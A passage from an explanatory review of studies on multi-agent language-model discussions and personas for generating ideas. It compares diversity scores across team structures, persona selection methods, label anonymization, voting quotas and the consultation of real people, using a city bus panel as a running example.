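The students produced the most diverse proposals and the interdisciplinary experts the least diverse, but the order was reversed for quality. The students' proposals were also individually the least novel, although they were the easiest to carry out.

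The appendices conflict on the role-free senior team's score within a topic. A comparison with mixed models implies 1.66, while other experiments give 3.09 for what is described as the same team. An interdisciplinary team is also listed with a score of 3.09, so at least one label is probably wrong.

These personas differ in seniority and field, but none is given a gender, race or disability, so the experiment can at most test stereotypes about roles. The student prompt contains one such stereotype, a beginner who relies on textbooks and may make naive assumptions. The team with this persona had the highest diversity score.

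### Why the expert team scored lowest

The experts' 924 titles contained only 729 different words, compared with 958 in the students' 632 titles. This does not necessarily mean that expert personas narrow the range of ideas, because the interdisciplinary team had the same three fields on all 20 topics, even learning theory and software infrastructure. The final prompt also told the AI expert to fuse principles from biology and medicine, an instruction the students did not receive. Words such as "multi-scale", "clinical" and "biological" were among the most common in the experts' titles.

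This repetition across topics lowers the experts' overall score. The students' score was 74% higher than the experts' for all topics together, but only 25% higher within a topic, so much of the difference came from experts making similar proposals on different topics. The personas and their instructions did cause this similarity, but it could disappear if a developer chose experts to suit each topic.

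Chen and colleagues attribute the low diversity of the experts' ideas to a combination of expertise and hierarchy. This explanation doesn't fit the interdisciplinary team well, because its prompts give none of the three experts authority over the others.

### Senior personas among equals

To separate the effects of seniority and hierarchy, the researchers compared senior and junior personas in discussions without a leader. They also varied the tone of the instructions, from directive ("focus on X") to exploratory ("explore freely"). The scores are averages within a topic.

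| Personas | Directive instructions | Exploratory instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 3.09 | 2.95 |
| Junior | 2.90 | 2.87 |

Senior personas produced slightly more diverse ideas (p = 0.031), and tone had no significant effect. Without the 3.09, the score with conflicting labels, the remaining difference between seniors and juniors is small enough to be due to chance. With or without that score, making the personas senior did not narrow their ideas. Another experiment tested the personas with two ways of organizing the discussion, and seniors also scored higher than students in both.

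### Teams with a leader

The leader in the second team began each round by assigning each collaborator part of the topic. In one session on reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error), the leader assigned one collaborator the balance between exploring and exploiting and the other the problem of scale. Neither proposed another direction, and the final title included the phrase "Scalable Continuous Control". In a student session on causal reasoning, by contrast, the first speaker asked how researchers can check their assumptions when they don't know the true causes, which gave the others a new problem to discuss.

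Collaborators opened with agreement or deference in about 61% of leader-led sessions and with disagreement in fewer than 1%. However, their prompt told them to follow the leader's assignments, so the result doesn't show that agents defer to a senior persona on their own. Collaborators also wrote only 337 words per session, compared with the students' 1,203, which left the leader less material to draw on.

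At two other temperature settings, role-free teams had within-topic diversity scores of 3.39 and 3.45, while leader-led teams scored 2.79 both times. Having a leader seems to have reduced diversity by 18% to 19%, although the conflicting labels leave some doubt about whether both teams used the same discussion format. Across all topics, leader-led teams were the second most diverse, so their proposals may have differed more from one topic to the next.

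A leader could also strengthen a stereotype by assigning topics by persona. If the traffic engineer on the bus panel told the wheelchair user to cover ramps and the student to cover fares, both might fail to mention missed connections.

### Larger groups

Chen and colleagues next increased the group from three agents to seven. The average Vendi score within a topic rose from 3.09 to 3.32, with a peak of 3.37 at six agents. They also divided the score by the number of agents and found that diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47.

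The ratio falls mostly because the diversity score is divided by a larger number of agents. It would have dropped to 3.09/7 = 0.44 even if the larger groups had added no diversity. The ratio also doesn't measure what each agent contributed, because the score compares proposals from 50 sessions, and each session produced one proposal regardless of group size. More than doubling the number of agents increased diversity by only 7%, which is a more informative result than the ratio.

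Diversity rose on 17 of the 20 topics, and topics with more varied proposals at the start didn't gain more from extra agents, so the agents had not simply exhausted the topics. A larger group can still be worthwhile for other purposes. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, VirSci's simulated scientists performed best with eight members and five rounds, but the main comparison there uses novelty scores, not diversity.

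### Writing before talking, and talking in subgroups

In the nominal group technique, which management researchers developed for human meetings, everyone writes down ideas independently before discussing them. In Chen and colleagues' version, the agents wrote their first-round contributions without seeing each other's, then discussed them. The next table compares this version with the standard discussion and with a format in which the agents spoke in turn and could read the full history. All scores are averages within a topic.

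| Team and model | Standard discussion | Full history | Writing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, DeepSeek-V3 | 2.76 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| Seniors without distinct roles, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.66 or 3.09 | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| AI, biology and medicine experts, GPT-5.1 | 1.66 | 2.82 | 2.53 |

Independent writing made the discussions more varied at the start, but didn't reliably do the same for the final proposals. Compared with the full-history format, it lowered diversity for the seniors on all 20 topics and made no significant difference for the students. For GPT-5.1, independent writing was much better than the standard discussion but worse than the full-history format.

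One possible reason is that agents writing alone all begin with the model's most likely ideas, so separate sessions start with similar ideas. In a discussion, each message responds to the last, and chance differences can lead sessions to different ideas. The final step also matters, because each session had to merge its ideas into one proposal. A system that kept every idea from the first round might benefit much more from independent writing.

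In the subgroup format, the program randomly divides the agents into small groups each round, and agents see only the messages from groups they have been in. A leader then reads the last few rounds and writes the proposal. The range of ideas recovered midway through these discussions, and a language model judged that a larger share of messages in the later rounds contained real criticism. These results describe the discussion, though, and the proposal could still omit an early idea if no one repeated it in the rounds the leader read.

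In an analysis of successive discussion rounds, the group's overall direction settled while the spread of ideas around it grew. Ideas within a single session can therefore become more varied even if many sessions reach similar conclusions.

### Does structure matter more than the model?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity comes mainly from how agents interact, not from a weakness of the model. But they also write that GPT-5.1, which was heavily trained to follow instructions and human preferences, stayed in "the same narrow consensus region" whatever personas and structures they tried. If so, no structure could make up for the model, which would be a serious problem for their main conclusion.

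But the paper's own measurements contradict the second claim. Changing the structure raised the diversity of GPT-5.1's expert teams by 70%, from 1.66 to 2.82. With student personas in the standard discussion, GPT-5.1 scored 2.87, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's 2.76 (p = 0.40). The paper also reports that GPT-5.1's expert teams were 46% less diverse than DeepSeek-V3's, but this figure uses the disputed score of 3.09 for DeepSeek-V3. With the 2.20 reported elsewhere in the paper, the gap is 24%.

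The topic-by-topic scores behind the 3.09 nearly match those of the senior team in the full-history format, so 3.09 may be the senior team's score in that format. If so, the team probably scored 1.66 in the standard discussion, and changing the format nearly doubled its score. That would be further evidence that structure matters.

The model also matters. When three student agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose from 2.76 to 3.40, with gains on 19 of the 20 topics. In a trial on five topics, the students' score did not improve, but the expert team's rose from 2.20 to 2.94. Models with different training can contribute variety that a persona prompt can't.

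The model and personas also affect which structure works best. The full-history format helped GPT-5.1's experts, but DeepSeek-V3's students did better in the standard discussion. Subgroups reduced diversity with o1-mini, though the comparison with other models is only suggestive because the personas weren't the same. The results best support the conclusion that structure can have a very large effect, but that a developer has to test it with the model and personas in question. This evidence comes only from AI research proposals, since the researchers didn't vary the structure on other tasks.

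### Pairs of experts

Straub and colleagues found a similar trade-off between range and quality in a much smaller experiment. They asked pairs of GPT-4.1 agents one question, how new technology could improve the training of medical professionals. The pairs were a doctor and a virtual-reality (VR) engineer, a dentist and an iPhone software engineer, a doctor and a nurse, and two generalists. Each pair worked separately, together, and separately then together. The results cover about 30 ideas per pair for each way of working.

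The main measure was cluster purity. An algorithm groups ideas by meaning, and purity is the share of ideas that come from the most common agent in their group. With two equally productive agents, 0.5 means the groups don't separate the agents at all. Working separately, the dentist and software engineer scored 0.80, the doctor and VR engineer 0.74, the generalists 0.53, and the doctor and nurse 0.50. Working together reduced the first two scores to 0.70.

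Purity measures whether two agents write about different things, but not how many, so two agents that each repeated a single idea could score a perfect 1. The next table uses the published theme counts for a better comparison. It gives the effective number of themes in both agents' combined ideas, calculated as 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. Ten equally common themes would score 10.

| Mode | Doctor and VR engineer | Two generalists |
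|---|---|---|
| Separate | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Together | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| Separate, then together | 5.9 | 8.4 |

The experts covered fewer themes than the generalists in every mode, and both pairs covered the fewest in the mixed mode. Many of the experts' ideas were about simulation, VR and touch feedback, as one would expect from a VR engineer. The difference may be partly due to labeling, because the researchers used eight themes for the experts and ten for the generalists. Chance could also account for some of it, because each cell had only one set of ideas.

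GPT-5 graders gave the expert pair higher scores for novelty and depth, especially in the mixed mode. Two of the four graders had the personas of a doctor and a VR engineer, so they may have favored ideas from their own fields.

Expert personas slightly widened the range of ideas in another experiment. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini agents propose, criticize and revise research ideas. When every agent was a general AI researcher, removing near-duplicates left 77% of the ideas. This rose to 81% when the agents that proposed and revised ideas were specialists, such as a "Physics-AI" researcher, but was 76% when only the critics were specialists. Each condition produced 700 ideas, so the gain was about 28 distinct ideas.

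Repeated revision had a larger effect in the same experiment. The share of distinct ideas rose to 85% after three rounds of criticism and 86% after four. But a single model revised its own work in those conditions, so the gain doesn't show that talking to other personas helps.

### The earlier case for role-play

Lu and colleagues argued earlier for combining roles with discussion. Four GPT-3.5 agents took standard creativity tests over five rounds, with roles from ten that GPT-4 had written, including a startup founder, an environmentalist and a digital nomad. The researchers also tested the roles and the special discussion prompts separately. The table shows originality on a scale from 1 to 5 and how many different kinds of ideas there were, both judged by a language model.

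| Condition | Uses for an object: originality | Uses for an object: kinds | Things that fit a description: originality | Things that fit a description: kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no role | 3.47 | 8.82 | 2.46 | 5.82 |
| Several agents, roles only | 4.58 | 9.39 | 3.33 | 10.89 |
| Several agents, discussion prompts only | 3.95 | 8.82 | 3.28 | 11.28 |
| Several agents, both | 4.44 | 9.68 | 3.65 | 11.11 |

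Adding roles to the discussion prompts made answers more original on both tests but hardly changed the number of kinds of idea. On the first test, roles without the discussion prompts produced the most original answers. On the second, using several agents nearly doubled the number of kinds even without roles, partly because they gave more answers. The count of kinds is also rough, because in the full version of the first test the judge counted more kinds (9.68) than relevant answers (9.19).

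Human raters agreed that the full system was more original than a single agent on all four tests. On uses for an object, though, they scored it almost the same as an ordinary debate without roles (3.84 against 3.80).

The roles were again occupations and outlooks, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that future sets of roles should cover more demographic groups. Their published example also shows how much the ideas from different roles can overlap. When asked for creative uses for an umbrella, the environmentalist suggested a shelter for small animals and the futurist suggested a virtual-reality display. But the environmentalist, the futurist and a creative professional all proposed an art installation and a holder for hanging plants before they had seen each other's answers.

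## Choosing personas and arranging the discussion to keep more viewpoints

A developer can intervene at any of the four steps, but fixing one may not help the others. For example, a balanced set of profiles won't preserve an unusual idea if the panel's final vote drops every proposal with only one supporter.

| Remedy | Step it acts on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or generating a wider set of profiles | Skewed profiles | The widest set may represent hardly anyone |
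| Self-reflection and fine-tuning | Stereotyped role-play | Tested on who gets which task, not on ideas |
| Independent writing and subgroups | Unequal influence | The effect varies with the model and personas |
| Hiding who wrote each message | Unequal influence | Agents may lose relevant information |
| Quotas for ideas and votes | Unequal influence | An idea can still lose the vote |
| Showing readers the whole debate | Narrower set of ideas | Readers may still ignore opposing views |
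| Consulting members of the group | All four | Recruitment, payment and time |

### Covering a population or seeking its extremes

In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) split the choice of profiles into two decisions. A developer chooses whether to select profiles from an existing pool or generate new ones, and whether to try to cover the pool or find its extremes. Their methods compare only the profiles' embeddings, not the resulting ideas, so a developer can reuse the same personas for other tasks.

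Suppose five riders take the bus 1, 5, 6, 7 and 11 times a week, and the panel has room for only two of them. The first objective is coverage, the share of all N riders who are close to someone on the panel:

Coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[distance from rider i to the nearest chosen rider ≤ r]

The second is dispersion, the smallest distance between any two chosen riders. With a radius r of one trip, three possible pairs compare as follows:

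| Chosen riders (trips a week) | Coverage | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| 6 and 11 | 4 of 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 11 | 2 of 5 | 10 |

The second pair has the best coverage (tied with 1 and 6), but it leaves out the person who rides once a week. The third pair has the best dispersion but leaves out everyone in the middle.

Moon and colleagues' program finds the smallest radius at which five personas can cover 90% of the pool. The other 10% may be far from every persona, so a set that meets the 90% target could still leave out a group that makes up 2% of the profiles. The pool also had only 997 profiles, originally from Persona Hub, which doesn't represent any real population.

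One method for generating profiles divides the space of possible profiles into 1,024 cells and tries to write profiles for each reachable cell equally often. This raised the share of occupied cells from 62.3% to 96.5%. The other method, called evolution, repeatedly picks isolated profiles and has a model rewrite them to be more unusual. It mainly keeps rewrites that are farther from their nearest neighbor than the original was and in a less crowded area. The pool grew to 1,869 profiles, from which the program chose the five that were most spread out.

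### How far the extreme personas widened the ideas

Moon and colleagues tested the personas on the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses for an everyday object such as a fork. For each of seven objects, Gemma-4-31B produced 25 uses, five per persona. The diversity score in the table measures how much space the embeddings of the valid ideas span. The last column gives the mean pairwise cosine distance for the same ideas.

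| Five personas | Share of the pool covered | Diversity | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.42 | 0.188 |
| Random | 58.9% | 1.54 | 0.202 |
| Selected for coverage | 90.1% | 1.50 | 0.193 |
| Selected for dispersion | 0.5% | 1.96 | 0.202 |
| Evolved, then selected for dispersion | 0.2% | 2.53 | 0.214 |

The evolved personas scored 79% higher on diversity than the model did without personas, but only 14% higher on cosine distance. On cosine distance, selecting personas for dispersion was no better than choosing them at random. The published error margins come from repeated runs with the same personas, so they don't show how much the score would vary with a different random set of five.

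The number of categories is better evidence that the ideas themselves differed. People sorted the uses into categories, and the number of categories per valid use was 0.29 without personas, 0.33 with random personas and 0.43 with evolved ones. Usefulness, as rated by a language model, fell slightly, by 5.1% (0.22 points on a five-point scale), and 98.5% of the evolved personas' uses were valid.

It is less certain that more varied profiles generally lead to more varied answers. Across 14 ways of choosing personas, the correlation between the two was 0.40, with a 90% interval from −0.19 to 0.78, so it could be zero. A comparison of matched sets is more convincing. Moon and colleagues kept the pool and the distance measure the same but chose personas for dispersion instead of coverage, and the answers became more varied in all six cases on each of two tests.

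Meaningful personas weren't necessary for a high diversity score. Profiles made with nonsense words instead of meaningful ones scored 3.14, even after the researchers removed the nonsense words from the answers, although only 69% of those answers were valid. A prompt that defined creativity without using a persona scored 5.15. Adding the evolved personas to that prompt raised its score to 6.11, but the ideas' usefulness was then only 3.38, compared with 4.30 for the plain prompt. Developers should therefore try a better prompt first, since it takes fewer resources than evolving a pool of profiles. Planning a list before writing it also takes few resources, and Deng and colleagues got their widest range of ideas by combining planning with personas.

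The second test used five open-ended questions from the collection behind *Artificial Hivemind*. The Vendi score rose from 1.39 without personas to 2.17 with random personas and 2.81 with evolved ones, but the average quality rating fell from 4.84 to 4.43 and then to 3.48. The size of the drop is uncertain because the model that gave the ratings agreed only weakly with people (a rank correlation of 0.16). Combining the evolved personas with a prompt that had the model try several ways of reasoning brought quality back to 4.86, but it also lowered the Vendi score to 1.81, removing most of the added diversity.

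Personas can also make ideas less novel but more useful. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) found that giving each agent in a GPT-4.1 team a different persona lowered novelty from 0.541 to 0.480 and raised usefulness from 0.534 to 0.585. This may be because the agents kept to ideas that were realistic for their roles. Overall creativity stayed about the same. Whether personas increase novelty or usefulness evidently depends on the personas, the model or the task, so a developer has to measure both.

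### Representing people is different from provoking ideas

The coverage figures show how much these two aims can differ. The five personas selected for dispersion covered only five of the 997 profiles (0.5%), so each represented only itself. The evolved set covered about two. Moon and colleagues likewise conclude that the personas that best represent a population may not elicit the widest range of ideas.

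On the bus panel, a set of personas selected for coverage would probably include an ordinary commuter who misses the same connection every week. A set selected for dispersion might replace the commuter with a retired sailor and a competitive cyclist. Their suggestions could help staff who have run out of ideas, but they would be weak evidence of what riders want, so reporting them as riders' views would be a misuse of the panel.

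Searching for extremes may also reward caricature. A profile can become more distant from the others by combining traits that rarely go together or by exaggerating one trait to the exclusion of the rest, and the distance measure can't distinguish between the two. Unusual combinations may even reduce stereotyping, since Liu, Diab and Fried found that personas with an unusual stance produced less exaggerated text. Exaggerating one trait would increase stereotyping, and the resulting answers would still count as more diverse. Moon and colleagues compared some of the answers with people's answers to the same task, but not with answers from people who fit the profiles.

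How much the personas differ from each other seems to matter more than how strange each one is. Terwiesch and colleagues found that outlandish characters, such as a sentient cloud, produced less varied products than ordinary students with different backgrounds. Their characters were all strange in a similar, whimsical way, whereas Moon and colleagues selected the five profiles that were farthest apart. Fitting the personas to the question may help more than either approach. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, personas that another method wrote specifically for each object scored 3.46 on diversity, compared with 2.53 for the evolved personas, though fewer of the uses they suggested were valid (93.0% against 98.5%).

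A developer who wants both representation and unusual ideas could run two panels. The first would reserve seats for groups whose concerns must appear, and the second would use extreme personas to add ideas. Keeping the panels' proposals separate would let the city's staff see which ones are meant to reflect riders' needs. Running two panels would also roughly double the cost.

### Hiding whose answer is whose

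A wider set of personas doesn't help if the agents abandon their ideas as soon as they disagree. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured how much an agent's decision depends on whether an answer appears as its own or as another agent's. In their main experiment, five agents based on the same model answered multiple-choice questions, and each then saw one peer's answer. When the two answers differed, the researchers recorded

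- conformity, the share of cases in which the agent switched to its peer's answer, and
- obstinacy, the share in which it repeated its own.

Conformity and obstinacy can add up to less than 1 because an agent may switch to a third answer. Since the agents were identical, their own answers should on average have been as good as their peers', so conformity and obstinacy should have been about equal. A gap between them suggests that the labels affected the decision.

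Choi and colleagues explain the gap with a simple model. Think of an agent's confidence as points spread over the possible answers. Seeing an answer again adds points to it, and the number added may depend on the label:

Conformity − obstinacy = [(bₚ − bₒ) + (wₚ − wₒ)] / total points

Here the peer's answer starts with bₚ points and gains wₚ when the agent sees it, while the agent's own answer starts with bₒ points and gains wₒ. Suppose the student agent starts with 5 points for a night service and 3 for more frequent buses, which its peer proposes. If the peer's answer gains 3 points and its own gains 1, both end with 6, and the agent is equally likely to choose either. If both gain 2, the night service leads by 7 to 5, and the agent keeps it 58% of the time.

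The remedy, which requires no extra training, is to remove the labels so that an agent gives equal weight to its own answer and other agents' answers. A standard debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's own most recent opinion and the rest as other agents' opinions. The anonymized version labels them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and puts them in random order, so the agent isn't told which answer it gave.

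Removing the labels had the largest effect on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answering medical exam questions. With labels, agents switched to the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept their own in 19.2%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without labels, they switched in 51.2% and kept their own in 48.8%, a gap of 2.4 points. Agents without labels also gave up correct answers for wrong ones 64.3% less often, while they corrected wrong answers only 14.9% less often.

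The labels made agents favor the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. In the other two, both with Mistral-7B, they made agents favor their own. Removing the labels usually brought the gap between these two tendencies close to zero. But for a small Llama model on the medical questions, the gap changed from 0.151 to −0.157, so the agents switched from favoring their peers' answers to favoring their own. The bias also grew between the first and second rounds of debate, so a developer should hide the labels from the start.

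Anonymizing made little difference to the groups' accuracy. For a brainstorming panel, the increase in obstinacy is more important, because an unusual proposal needs at least one agent that keeps supporting it. But agents can still see how many others hold each opinion. In Choi and colleagues' model, four opposing answers together still add four times as many points as the agent's own, even if every answer has equal weight. Showing each distinct proposal only once would hide the count, though they didn't test this.

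### Whether anonymity would reduce demographic bias

The identities in this experiment were "self" and "peer", not social groups, so it is only an inference that anonymity would also reduce demographic bias. The inference is reasonable for the single-round tests in *From Single to Societal*, because only the persona label varied and an agent that couldn't see it would have had no basis for discriminating.

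In a real discussion, a message's text may reveal the writer's persona even without a label. A proposal that begins "as a wheelchair user" isn't anonymous, and an agent could easily guess who wrote a message about lecture times. Another model would have to rewrite every message to remove such clues, and it could also remove the details that made a proposal useful. Anonymity also doesn't change how readily a persona gives in. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, the agents couldn't see each other's profiles, but agreeable personas were still easier to persuade.

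Hiding persona labels sometimes hides relevant experience. If a rider reports that the ramp on route 12 jams, it matters whether that person uses the ramp every day or has only seen it from a seat. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that identity can be useful when it reflects real differences in expertise, and they checked for this loss in a medical test with five personas, including a doctor. Without labels, agents switched to the doctor's answer in 34.8% of disagreements instead of 52.2%, and to a generic assistant's answer in 42.9% instead of 64.3%. Both rates fell by a third, and the agents had not favored the doctor even when labels were shown.

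This result is only weakly reassuring. The doctor and the assistant were the same model with different prompts, and both were right about 80% of the time, so the agents had little reason to defer to the doctor. The published example prompts also describe peers only as "other agents", so the agents may not have known which one was the doctor. The percentages match counts as low as 8 out of 23 and 6 out of 14, so the sample could have been very small.

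How much useful information anonymity removes probably depends on how the developer made the persona. An invented wheelchair user has no experience of the ramp, so hiding the label removes only the model's associations with it. If the profile contains a real rider's survey answers, the source is worth keeping. The program could attach it to the claim ("reported by a daily ramp user") and leave out age, race and gender. It could also collect anonymous votes first and reveal the sources afterward, so that the labels don't affect the votes but the staff can still judge the evidence.

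### Quotas for ideas and votes

A quota gives every persona the same number of chances to contribute. In Dorn and colleagues' system, every persona proposed its two ideas before voting opened, and none could vote for its own. The quota prevented a talkative agent from contributing most of the ideas, and the delayed vote meant that early votes couldn't discourage later proposals.

Dorn and colleagues never ran the system without quotas, so the effect of the quotas is unknown. The rules guarantee that every persona can propose something, but not that any of its ideas will make the final list. The rule against voting for one's own ideas could even harm a viewpoint held by only one agent. If only the wheelchair-user agent cares about ramp repairs, the rule takes away the one vote its proposal was sure to get. Reserving one place on the final list for each persona would protect the proposal better,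 though a weak idea might then displace a stronger one.

A minority concern can also appear in another persona's proposal. In one session on AI smart glasses, the accessibility advocate objected that almost every suggestion assumed the user could see. The travel enthusiast then proposed a navigation feature for accessibility and credited the advocate. This single example suggests that counting only the winning ideas each persona proposed would underestimate its influence, though the credit comes from the agent's own account of its reasoning.

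More discussion time can't replace these rules. Dorn and colleagues ran 34 sessions with between 0 and 25 minutes of discussion before anyone could submit an idea. With more discussion, the share of earlier contributions that fed into the average idea rose from 0% to 83%, based on the sources the agents cited. The distance between ideas hardly changed (r = 0.16, not significant). Dorn and colleagues conclude that the range depends mainly on which personas take part. Their results are compatible with that, but they didn't test it, because they used the same 13 personas throughout.

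### Letting people read the disagreement

If the city's staff read only a merged list, they will miss a viewpoint even if the agents kept it in their debate. Showing them the debate would prevent this, provided they pay attention to the parts they disagree with.

Shi and colleagues used an eye tracker to measure how long readers looked at arguments against their own position, adjusting for the amount of text on each side. They recruited 40 people aged 18 to 34 at a university and got usable data from 39. Each person explored four controversial topics with a debate system and four with a search engine that showed arguments for and against side by side. In the debate system, GPT-4 generated personas with different professions but no stated stance, and each persona contributed one argument per round. Readers could edit or replace the personas and start new rounds.

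The debates had no significant overall advantage over the search engine. They mainly helped people who scored high on a questionnaire about closed-mindedness. These people generally looked less at opposing arguments, but the debate format weakened this tendency. The debates worked less well for readers who already knew the topic, who said in interviews that they lost interest when later rounds added little of substance. The debate text was also less dense and easier to read than the search results, which may partly explain the shorter viewing times.

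*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a more favorable result. People judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after reading a debate between AI systems than after consulting a single AI adviser, even if they had strong prior beliefs. The two studies measured different outcomes, but their different baselines may explain much of the contrast. A single adviser can leave out the opposing case, while Shi and colleagues' search engine always showed it. If so, readers benefit mainly from seeing both sides, and a plain list of proposals with the objections to each might work as well as a conversation among personas and would be quicker to read.

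### Asking the people concerned

All of these remedies rearrange what the model already associates with a group. Members of the group can supply what is missing by correcting the profiles, pointing out answers that sound like an outsider's imitation, adding concerns that no agent raised, and checking whether the final list still includes those concerns.

The evidence for consulting real people is indirect. Dorn and colleagues included no real users in their sessions, though they suggest giving future personas access to user feedback and other real-world data. The best reason to expect a benefit is Wang and colleagues' finding that models playing a person with impaired vision usually sounded less like people with impaired vision than like outsiders imitating them. Özkan's results also suggest that a few of a person's real answers help more than an invented backstory. Neither experiment measured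 whether a panel produced ideas it would otherwise have missed.

To test this directly, the city could ask one group of wheelchair users what they need from the buses and keep their answers as a reference list. A second group would review the profiles and the agents' proposals. The researchers would then compare how many of the first group's concerns appeared in the final list with and without the review. The groups need to be separate because otherwise the reviewers would just repeat the answers used to score them.

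Asking one person isn't enough, because members of a group differ. Suppose 30% of wheelchair users have trouble with missed connections, and each of them would mention it if asked. As with small panels of profiles, the chance of hearing the concern rises with the number of people, from 30% with one to 83% with five and 94% with eight. If only 10% share a concern, eight people give a 57% chance of hearing it. Recruiting, paying and listening to eight people takes far longer than running five agents, and volunteers may not be typical. But they can report that the ramp on route 12 jams, which a persona could not supply unless someone had put it in the prompt.
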